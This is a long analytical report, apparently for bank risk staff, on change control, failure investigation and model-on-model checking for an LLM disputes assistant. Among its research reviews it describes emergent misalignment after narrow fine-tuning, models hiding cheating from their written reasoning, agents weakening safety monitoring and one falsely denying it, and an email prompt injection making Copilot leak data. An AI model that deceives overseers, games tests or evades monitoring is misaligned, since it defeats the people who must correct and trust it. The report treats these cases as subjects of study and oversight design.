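Still, the case doesn't show that the same thing would happen to the disputes assistant. Anthropic's interface for developers, which a bank would normally use, was unaffected. Customers of that interface write their own system prompts, so a bank would have to make the third mistake itself. The account also comes from the company responsible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes users who doubted the company's explanation for clearing old reasoning, or who wanted to be told whenever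 the system prompt changed. The disputes assistant is closer to an automated process, where one of these users pointed out that a drop in quality may stay hidden until several tasks later, while a person working with the tool notices it at once.

Anthropic has since tightened its rules for prompts and, in effect, now treats changes to them as seriously as changes to code. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt goes through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers continue to test the effect of individual lines. New tools make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and an instruction written for one model should apply only to that model. Any change that might make the product less capable also gets a gradual release and a soak period, in which it runs for a while before wider release. More of the staff will use exactly the version that customers have.

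### Can a narrow change have effects elsewhere?

The length limits affected code quality, which is at least related to how much a model writes. Research on fine-tuning has found effects much less related to the original change. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a small set of examples to teach it a particular task or style.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave essentially none. The fine-tuned model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security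 class, and the resulting model showed no such effect. So the code alone did not cause the behavior, and the apparent intent behind it seems to have mattered.

The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A later version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported rates as high as 50% in some models.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced and extended this finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, one model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. The researchers also looked inside the models for patterns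 of activity that had become stronger. The most important one normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. They propose that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice of any sort strengthens the bad characters.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, though some of that may reflect lost ability, and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. The researchers suspect that their training method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Model size did not predict which models were vulnerable.

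The same experiment shows how easily a test can miss the damage. The models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the eight questions from the original study, a much weaker result than that study found. But their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18, which the eight questions did not reveal.

Other researchers have questioned the published misalignment rates. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) had different automated judges grade the same answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5% to 5.9% of its coherent answers were still graded as misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used human-written chemistry answers from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the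 highest-rated ones also caused some. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, however, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary web documents about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, while artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did.

The effect is real, but nobody can yet predict its size for a given model and dataset. A bank that fine-tuned its assistant on past staff decisions would probably have far fewer bad examples than these experiments used. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health answers, or three-quarters of the code, were wrong. More generally, a change can affect behaviour outside its subject. If the bank trains the assistant to write more politely, the regression test has to cover refunds, fraud and the treatment of different customer groups as well as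 politeness.

Researchers disagree about how easily more training can repair such a model. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment with 120 examples of secure code, although some kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their earlier level. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw a rapid recovery at first, but the recovery largely disappeared when they made the good answers about as long as the bad ones. Restoring the old weights is a much safer way to undo the change, if someone has kept a copy.

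### How many cases does a regression test need?

Suppose the old version of the assistant gets 90% of a difficult set of disputes right, and the new version would get 87%. The bank wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none. If each version answers its own random set of cases, the number needed per version is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / (0.90 - 0.87)²
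  = 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009
  ≈ 1,770
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small fall takes many cases. A fall from 90% to 89% would take almost 15,000 per version.

With 200 cases per version, the chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 87% is about 15%. Anthropic hasn't said how many tasks its evaluations contain, but a drop that size could easily go unnoticed in a set of a few hundred, even if the set covers the right subject.

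The bank needs fewer cases if it tests both versions on the same ones. Only the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong then help determine which is better. If only the old version is right on 5% of cases and only the new version is right on 2%, they disagree on 7%, and the difference in accuracy is still three points. The bank then needs roughly 7.85 × 0.07 / 0.0009, or about 610, cases.

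| How the versions are tested | Share of cases on which only one is right | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cases | Not applicable | 1,770 per version |
| Same cases | 10% | 870 |
| Same cases | 7% | 610 |
| Same cases | 5% | 435 |

Nondeterminism offsets some of this reduction in cases. In the maths tests by Xin and colleagues, server load alone changed 2.5% of one model's answers. If it added 2.5 percentage points of disagreement here, the number of cases would rise from 610 to about 830.

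These scores are lower than the bank would accept on ordinary disputes, where its limit is one error in 200. To detect a rise from one error in 200 to one in 100, it would need about 4,700 cases per version if the two versions were tested on separate cases. Testing that many is practical because staff have to decide the right outcome for each past dispute only once. A program can then compare every later version's decisions with those outcomes. A person still has to read the explanations written for customers.

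The bank should store the old version's answers as well as the questions. If the vendor replaces a model without warning, the bank can't run the old one again, but it can still compare the new answers with the stored ones, case by case.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Form

ally approving every new model version would be slow, and the approval may not be finished before a vendor's deadline. Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with devices whose makers want to keep retraining them. Since 2022, US law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later carry out the changes it describes without a new application.

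FDA guidance issued in December 2024 divides the plan into three parts. The same parts would work for the disputes assistant.

| Part of the plan | What the device maker provides | What the bank could write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Moving to the same vendor's next dated version; rewording the prompt without altering refund policy |
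| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks | 870 stored disputes, a separate set of frauds, then two weeks on 10% of live disputes |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | What could go wrong for customers, and how the tests would reveal it |

If the new version fails a test in the protocol, the bank doesn't release it under the plan. A change of vendor, a new payment tool or a refund limit of $500 would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

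Under this method, approvers decide beforehand what evidence would satisfy them instead of trying to predict what a change will do. Deciding beforehand also makes it harder to lower the standard when a retirement date is close. The analogy is weaker for a bank because a device maker controls its own model and knows when it retrains it, while the bank, like the hospital, uses a model that someone else controls. The bank's plan can govern when it adopts a new version, but not what the vendor does to a version already in use.

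The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness but probably not the disputes assistant. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count.

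The Act's test therefore depends partly on a change's effects, however small the edit. That suits learned models, because changing one line of a prompt can matter more than adding a server. But to apply the test, the firm has to know about the change and measure its effects.

### Detecting changes that nobody announced

Audit guidance often assumes that the firm controls model updates. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, warns of "silent logic shifts" after retraining and recommends that only approved changes reach live systems. It also recommends recording the model version, input and output for each decision. A bank that uses a vendor's model can keep those records but may be unable to approve updates.

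Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, proposes replacing the record of changes with a detector of changes. Iyer supports this by scoring model teams against invented scenarios, so the proposal is reasoned but not tested on real teams. The bank can easily try the basic idea by sending the assistant the same test disputes every day and looking for decisions that differ from before.

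Suppose the bank uses 200 disputes. It first runs each one many times to find the usual decision, and learns that on a normal day about 2.5% of them, or five disputes, come out differently. If it sets the alarm to go off at 12 changed decisions, it should expect fewer than two false alarms a year. If an unannounced vendor update then raises the share of changed decisions to 9.5%, or 19 disputes, the alarm has about a 97% chance of going off on the first day.

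This takes far fewer cases than the regression test because it only has to show that the assistant has changed, not whether it has become better or worse. After an alarm, the bank reruns the cases to rule out chance and then runs the full regression set on the new version. Until the results are in, the bank can suspend the assistant's power to issue refunds, as it would when an acceptance certificate lapses. If accuracy has fallen by three points, a one-day delay means about 16 extra wrong decisions.

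Fixed cases also help the bank work out why the error rate on live disputes has risen. Either the disputes or the assistant may have changed. The test disputes stay the same, so if the assistant's decisions on them change, something in the system must be different. The bank still has to check its own prompt, documents and tools before it blames the vendor. It also needs the random sample of live disputes, because the fixed cases would not reveal a new kind of scam.

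A set of fixed cases can miss a fault that occurs only in unusual circumstances. Tests that each sent a single fresh message would never have found Claude Code's caching fault, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Some of the bank's 200 cases should therefore be long conversations that resume after a break. Running all 200 every day would add more than a third to the number of disputes the assistant handles. The bank could run fewer cases, but it would then take longer to notice a small change.

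### Verdict: must be redesigned

Change management starts with a request, but a vendor can alter a rented model without a request from the bank. The bank has to rely on detecting changes and on tests agreed in advance for the part of the system the vendor controls. The ordinary steps still work for the bank's own changes to prompts, documents, tools and limits, provided a reworded prompt gets the same regression test as a new model. If the bank pins a model version, changes to the weights also go through the ordinary steps, for about a year at a time.

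There is strong evidence that firms can't count on seeing changes, because vendors' own documents describe model names that switch to different versions and versions that expire. There is also good evidence that small changes can have wide effects, though the Claude Code report is one company's account and the rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on the model and the judge. The redesign has little evidence behind it. The calculations show what daily tests could detect under stated assumptions, but no bank has published results from running them.

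## Can an investigation find the root cause of a model's failure?

When a conventional refund program pays a customer twice, an investigator can usually find out why. The log shows two payments a few seconds apart on a day when the payment system was slow. The investigator reruns the case on a copy of the system with an artificial delay, and the program pays twice again. A programmer reads the code and finds that the program repeats any request that goes unanswered for a second, without checking whether the original went through. The programmer adds the check, the investigator reruns the case, and the program pays once.

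Root-cause analysis works here because the investigator can reproduce the failure, the failure comes from a defect in one place, and repairing that defect stops it. The investigator also needs an accurate record of the day of the failure, from the log or staff who were there.

The disputes assistant is harder to investigate. Suppose it refunds $45, against the bank's policy, to a customer who cancelled a hotel booking a day late and mentioned a lawyer. The investigator reruns the dispute, and the assistant refuses the refund. In nine more runs, it grants the refund six times. No line of code contains the mistake, and the assistant's fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

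### Older doubts about the single root cause

Safety researchers disputed the idea of a single root cause long before language models existed. An investigator works backwards from an accident through the events that led to it and has to stop somewhere. Leveson argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that the events themselves don't determine the stopping point, so the "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops. Investigators who want someone to blame, for example, tend to stop when they reach a person they can hold responsible.

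In 1995, an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who wanted a radio beacon called Rozo typed R into the flight computer. The computer used R for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, lists seven explanations for the mistake, each logically complete, and preventing another such crash means dealing with all of them. One is that the pilot didn't check the new course. Others are that the printed chart labelled Rozo with an R that the computer did not accept for it, and that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers.

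Cook, a doctor, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Cook's reason is that hospitals, power stations and transport networks have so many defences that several small faults must coincide before anything serious happens. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies this view to failures of websites and their infrastructure.

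Accidents sometimes happen when no part is faulty. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* examines a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in which the aircraft had no defects. The crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, after construction had changed the taxi route from the one on their chart. The course warns that belief in a root cause gives investigators an illusion of control, so they fix symptoms and the same accident happens again. Similarly, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) states that software usually causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

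So a search for one defect was already a poor way to investigate complicated failures. But these critics could still list the contributing causes, because someone could read the chart, examine the flight computer and ask the airline about its training. Making such a list is much harder when one of the contributors is a learned model on another company's servers.

### Three faults behind Claude's worse answers

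In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three faults in the software that served the models.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first request, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

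Another fault began on 25 August with a mistaken setting on one type of chip. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors.

The remaining fault had a history going back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes lost the most probable token when the temperature was 0. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

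The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic's engineers had found and repaired a real cause, but the repair exposed users to a worse fault. This is close to Cook's description of complex systems as always containing hidden faults that do no harm until something else changes.

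The fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault's behaviour changed with the operations around it and with whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the fault. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back that model too, as a precaution. This was sensible because users gained nothing by waiting for an explanation, but it means nobody knows for certain whether the fault affected Sonnet 4.

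The records were of limited help to the investigation. Anthropic's evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' ability to examine bad answers in conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change.

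Leveson distinguishes the events that lead directly to a loss, the conditions that produced those events, and the weak controls that allowed the conditions to arise. In this case, a wrong token was an event, the approximate method was a condition, and reliance on evaluations that could not detect the decline was a weak control. Anthropic acted on all three by switching to an exact method, which turned out to be only slightly slower, developing more sensitive evaluations, and promising to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

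Despite these difficulties, the investigation found specific defects in code and settings. Conventional software also has faults that appear only under certain conditions or vanish under a debugger. Ordinary root-cause analysis can therefore explain some failures of a learned system, if the investigator can see the software that runs the model.

### Why did ChatGPT keep mentioning goblins?

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful problem whose cause was harder to find. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. This did not seem alarming, but staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for a pattern.

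ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses shows how uneven this was:

```
Nerdy:             66.7 / 2.5  = 26.7
everything else:   33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34
ratio:             26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78
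```

Response for response, the Nerdy personality produced the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did.

A request for playfulness explains only part of this. OpenAI next looked at answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared how each reward signal had scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

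OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop: the reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the examples made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

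OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex, to suppress them. With a conventional program, fixing the source code would normally have protected the next version.

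The evidence that the reward contributed is good, because several comparisons support this. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, and OpenAI writes only that it "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. A more direct test would be to retrain the same model without the reward and count its mentions of goblins, but OpenAI reports no such run. It also doesn't explain why a reward for a nerdy style favoured goblins.

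### A broken part or a raised probability

The two companies found different kinds of cause and needed different records to find them.

| | Claude's worse answers | ChatGPT's creature words |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators found | Faults in routing, a chip setting and a method for choosing tokens | A reward that favoured certain words, and training data that probably spread them |
| Could they reproduce the problem? | Not on every model | Yes, as a higher rate of use |
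| What they needed to see | Server settings, the history of software changes, users' reports | Live traffic, answers from training, reward scores, fine-tuning data |
| Did the repair end it? | Anthropic reports that it resolved the faults | The next model still had the habit |

The cause OpenAI found made the word "goblin" more likely across millions of answers, but an investigator can't be certain it produced the goblin in any particular one. That goblin might have appeared anyway, since people sometimes mention goblins for good reasons. The bank's hotel refund may also have a statistical cause, which would explain why the assistant granted it in six runs out of ten.

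### What could a bank have found out alone?

If the disputes assistant had run on Sonnet 4 in August 2025, the routing error's effect would have depended on where the bank rented the model. Anthropic gives separate misrouting rates for its own service and for Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. The table assumes one request per dispute and 550 disputes spread evenly through the day.

| Where the bank rented Sonnet 4 | Share of requests misrouted | Disputes misrouted |
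|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 5 August | 0.8% | About 4 a day |
| Anthropic, in the worst hour | 16% | About 4 in that hour |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | About 1 a day |
| Google Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | Probably none in three weeks |

Many of these disputes would still have ended correctly. If misrouting had caused a wrong decision in one in ten of them, a bank renting its model from Anthropic would have made one more wrong decision every two or three days, on top of its usual three a day. Its monthly sample of 600 disputes would almost certainly not have shown the increase.

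Rerunning a failed dispute would not have helped much either. If each run has a 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong server, 20 runs have an 85% chance of never reaching it. The investigator would need about 370 runs for a 95% chance of reaching it once, and ten times as many for the same chance of seeing a wrong decision that occurs in one misrouted run in ten. These figures assume the runs are independent. Because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, a series of tests in one conversation might have reached only healthy servers.

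Some symptoms would have been easier to find. A simple program could have spotted Thai characters in a letter to an English-speaking customer, and the bank could have used its log to date the earliest case. The bank could also have found the goblins by comparing word counts in letters from before and after it changed models. By trying several system prompts, it might even have discovered that a playful one made goblins more common. But it could not have traced the goblins to the reward, because only the vendor has the reward scores.

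In a more serious case, researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise that the instructions came from an outsider, or had recognised this and obeyed anyway. They also could not fully determine what Microsoft's filters had checked. Without those details, outsiders can't properly judge whether Microsoft's fix is adequate.

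A bank can often limit the harm without knowing the cause, for instance by suspending the assistant's power to issue refunds. But to correct past decisions, it needs the cause, or at least the vendor's records. The bank would have handled about 13,200 disputes from 5 to 28 August, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 1,100 hours. Only about 106 of them would have gone to the wrong server, so with a list of those requests from Anthropic, staff could have finished the review in about nine hours.

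### Is a model's own account evidence?

After a human clerk makes a bad refund, the investigator asks the clerk why. The bank can ask the assistant too, but its answer is weak evidence, because the assistant reads the record of the dispute and writes a plausible reason for the decision it finds there. It could do the same for a decision that another model had made. Asking it ten times doesn't produce independent evidence, because every answer comes from the same model.

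Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this record is more useful. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models whose written reasoning contained plans to cheat on a test before they cheated, which gave investigators an obvious lead. But they also cite research showing that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces the answer.

Training can make the mismatch worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty (Google, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026), so the penalty is the likely cause.

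A model's denials are no more reliable than its explanations. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for two incidents in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of the agents had falsely denied doing so.

Human witnesses are unreliable too. Cook warns that people who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how clear the warning signs were. An investigator can check a clerk's story against the log and what other staff say, and should test the assistant's explanation too. If the assistant writes that it refunded the hotel booking because the customer had been ill, the investigator can remove the illness from the message, run the assistant again, and see whether the refunds stop.

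### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model while it works, so they don't have to rely on what it writes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations at Anthropic increasingly need this work. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of its input drove the decision. Written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to both. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

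Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now puts more effort into research that could improve safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Since leading specialists no longer focus mainly on complete explanations, a bank should not expect one when it investigates a $45 refund.

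Partial explanations may still help. A model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates the numbers at a middle layer into words for the concepts they represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards some of the noisier readings and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They present the result as preliminary.

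In the hotel dispute, such a tool might show that the model represented a legal threat just before it chose the refund, even though its explanation never mentioned one. This would suggest that the threat influenced the decision, but wouldn't prove it. The customer's message mentions a lawyer, so the model would probably represent a legal threat whether or not it affected the decision. To find out, the investigator would have to suppress the concept inside the model, or remove the mention of a lawyer from the message, and see whether the decision changed.

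These tools also need access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank renting a model doesn't normally have. A bank that runs an open model can try the tools itself, since Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released their code. Even Lindsey's team at Anthropic does not yet consider tools that translate internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Testing causes by removing them

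The bank needs an investigation that works when a failure occurs only some of the time. Investigators can ask what makes such refunds more likely instead of looking for the defect behind one of them.

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups, which help investigators decide where to look. System factors include training, the system prompt and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the customer's message, the documents the assistant retrieved and the tools it used. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the model handled its material, such as overlooking a date. Ezell and colleagues use this term without implying that the model has a human-like mind.

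In some cases, the logs are enough to find the cause. In one of their examples, a customer support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from reading a customer's order history. If the assistant's payment lookup failed in the same way, the log of tool calls would show the failure, and investigators would not need to study the model.

If the logs don't settle the matter, investigators can use ablation, which means removing one element at a time and measuring what happens. Anthropic used it on the lines of Claude Code's system prompt in 2026. In the hotel dispute, suppose the bank's system prompt contains the line "avoid legal disputes where possible". The investigator runs five versions of the case 100 times each, with these invented results:

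| Version of the case | Refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 62 |
| "My lawyer" changed to "my sister" | 31 |
| Without the prompt line about legal disputes | 34 |
| With both changes | 30 |
| Without the retrieved passage about hotels | 60 |

With 100 runs of each version, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 14 refunds. The passage about hotels therefore made no detectable difference. Removing either the lawyer or the prompt line had about the same effect as removing both, so the two mattered only in combination. Kitchen Soap describes this pattern, except that here the two causes together raise the chance of a refund without guaranteeing it.

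The bank can rewrite the prompt line, which it controls. But even without the lawyer, the assistant granted about 31 refunds in 100 runs, so about half of the original 62 would probably have happened anyway. The investigator can't say whether this particular customer got the money because of the lawyer. The remaining refunds may occur because the assistant has trouble applying the cancellation rule, which the bank could enforce in ordinary code.

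Changing "lawyer" to "sister" in the message is better than deleting the sentence, because deletion also shortens the message, which might itself change the result. Removing one element at a time can still miss a cause. If two retrieved passages are each enough to prompt a refund, removing only one will change nothing. Testing pairs would reveal this, but with ten elements and 100 runs per test, it adds 4,500 runs to the 1,000 needed to test each element alone. Testing every combination would take more than 100,000.

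If the bank runs its own model with exactly repeatable outputs, it has to vary the wording between runs. With any model, one dispute may be unusual, so the bank should make the same swap in a few hundred others before it concludes that lawyers generally affect refunds. It should then test the new prompt line on fresh disputes.

### What must the bank and the vendor keep?

These experiments are possible only if the bank has kept the assistant's exact input. For each dispute, the bank should store the system prompt, the customer's message, the retrieved passages in their original order, every tool call and its result, the output, and any written reasoning the vendor supplies. It should also record the time, the model version, the settings and the vendor's identifier for the request. At 50 kilobytes a dispute, a year's records would be about 10 gigabytes, so storage costs are not a serious obstacle.

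The bank can't rely on the vendor's copy of the model's inputs and outputs, because that copy may be gone when a customer complains about a refusal two months later. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some clients had agreements under which vendors stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents help people make financial decisions, and it seems reasonable to do the same where disputes about money may arise.

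Privacy is the harder problem, because dispute messages can mention illness, debt or divorce. Anthropic's experience suggests that strict access rules protect users but slow an investigation. The bank could decide in advance who may open a full record and why, and how long to keep it if nobody complains.

The bank also needs help from the vendor with anything on the vendor's side. A contract could set out specific duties.

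| Vendor's duty | Benefit in a case like the routing error |
|---|---|
| Report known faults, with dates, models and rates | The bank knows which period to review |
| Identify the bank's affected requests | Staff review about 106 disputes instead of 13,200 |
| Preserve logs when the bank reports a problem | The evidence survives the normal deletion date |
| Rerun the bank's cases on chosen servers | The bank learns whether misrouting changed its decisions |
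| Keep the failed version available for an inquiry | Investigators test the model that failed, not its replacement |

Anthropic's public report did much of what is required in the table's first row, but it came out only after the faults had affected users for weeks. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues also recommend giving investigators secure access to the model itself, perhaps on the vendor's premises, but this would be hard to justify for a few bad refunds.

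DORA requires a financial firm's contracts with technology suppliers to include help with incidents involving their services, free or at a cost agreed beforehand. It doesn't say that the help must include routing records or a retired model. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would have had developers analyse the root cause of a serious incident and report the chain of events behind it to the authorities, but not to a bank. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals depend mostly on voluntary cooperation, and that developers have little incentive to share what they find. A bank that sends 550 disputes a day to a large vendor probably has little power to demand more.

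### Verdict: must be redesigned

In root-cause analysis, investigators reproduce a failure and trace it to a defect, but neither step is dependable when the behaviour comes from training. Investigators can instead run an experiment to measure how often the failure happens, using the bank's own complete logs and records the vendor has agreed to provide. Root-cause analysis still works for the ordinary code around the model, and for the vendor's serving software if the vendor investigates.

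The evidence against the old method is fairly strong. OpenAI's inquiry found a cause that involved no faulty line of code, and Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce one fault on a model they thought it might have affected. But both companies investigated themselves, and they may be more willing to publish inquiries that succeed. Ablation uses ordinary experimental statistics, so there is good reason to expect it to work on prompts and documents. There is much less evidence that vendors will give a bank the records it needs.

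## Can one model serve as an independent check on another?

Even if the bank can't explain why the disputes assistant makes a bad refund, it may be able to stop the refund before the money leaves. Banks already do this for ordinary payments by having a second employee release them. Another language model could release the refunds, and it would read each dispute in seconds and cost much less than a person.

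### Why two people are safer than one

The employee who releases a payment gains nothing from a colleague's theft and could be fired for overlooking it. The two employees also know different things. The colleague has read the customer's letter, while the employee releasing the payment sees the day's other payments and may notice that four went to the same account. A thief could try to recruit the releasing employee, but would have to reveal the plan, share the money, and trust someone who might report it, and both would risk dismissal and prison.

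The protections a bank gets from having one employee check another don't apply to two models. The bank can't dismiss or prosecute a model, and two copies of one model can make the same mistake without colluding. If a dishonest customer finds wording that gets the bank's assistant to issue a refund, the same wording may well get past a second copy that checks the first.

US bank supervisors have a standard called effective challenge for people who check models. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve describes it as critical analysis by objective experts. They need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or the review of single payments, but its criteria still work well for judging whether one model can check another.

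Independence is harder to provide than expertise or standing. The bank can measure a checker's expertise by running it on past disputes, and can give the checker standing by making the payment system hold any refund it flags. If the checker's warnings only go into a log that nobody reads, it has no standing.

### How often do two checkers miss the same error?

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and the bank runs two checkers that each miss 5% of them. The number that get past both depends on the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses overlap only by chance, and 1 means that both checkers miss exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula, in which p1 and p2 are the two miss rates and r is the correlation:

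```
both miss = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 - p1)) × √(p2 × (1 - p2))

r = 0:     0.05 × 0.05           = 0.0025, or 0.25%
r = 0.5:   0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.0263, or about 2.6%
```

| Correlation | Share of errors both miss | Wrong decisions that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 |

One checker alone would let 50 through. A second checker would stop nearly all of those if the two checkers' misses were independent, but only about half if the correlation between their misses were 0.5.

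The same formula applies to the assistant and a single checker that decides each dispute for itself. Suppose the only choices are to refund or refuse, and each model gets one dispute in 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about five of the 200,000 disputes a year. At a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 500. Correlation matters more when errors are rare, because the formula's first term shrinks with the square of the error rate and the second only in proportion to it.

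### Separately written programs that failed together

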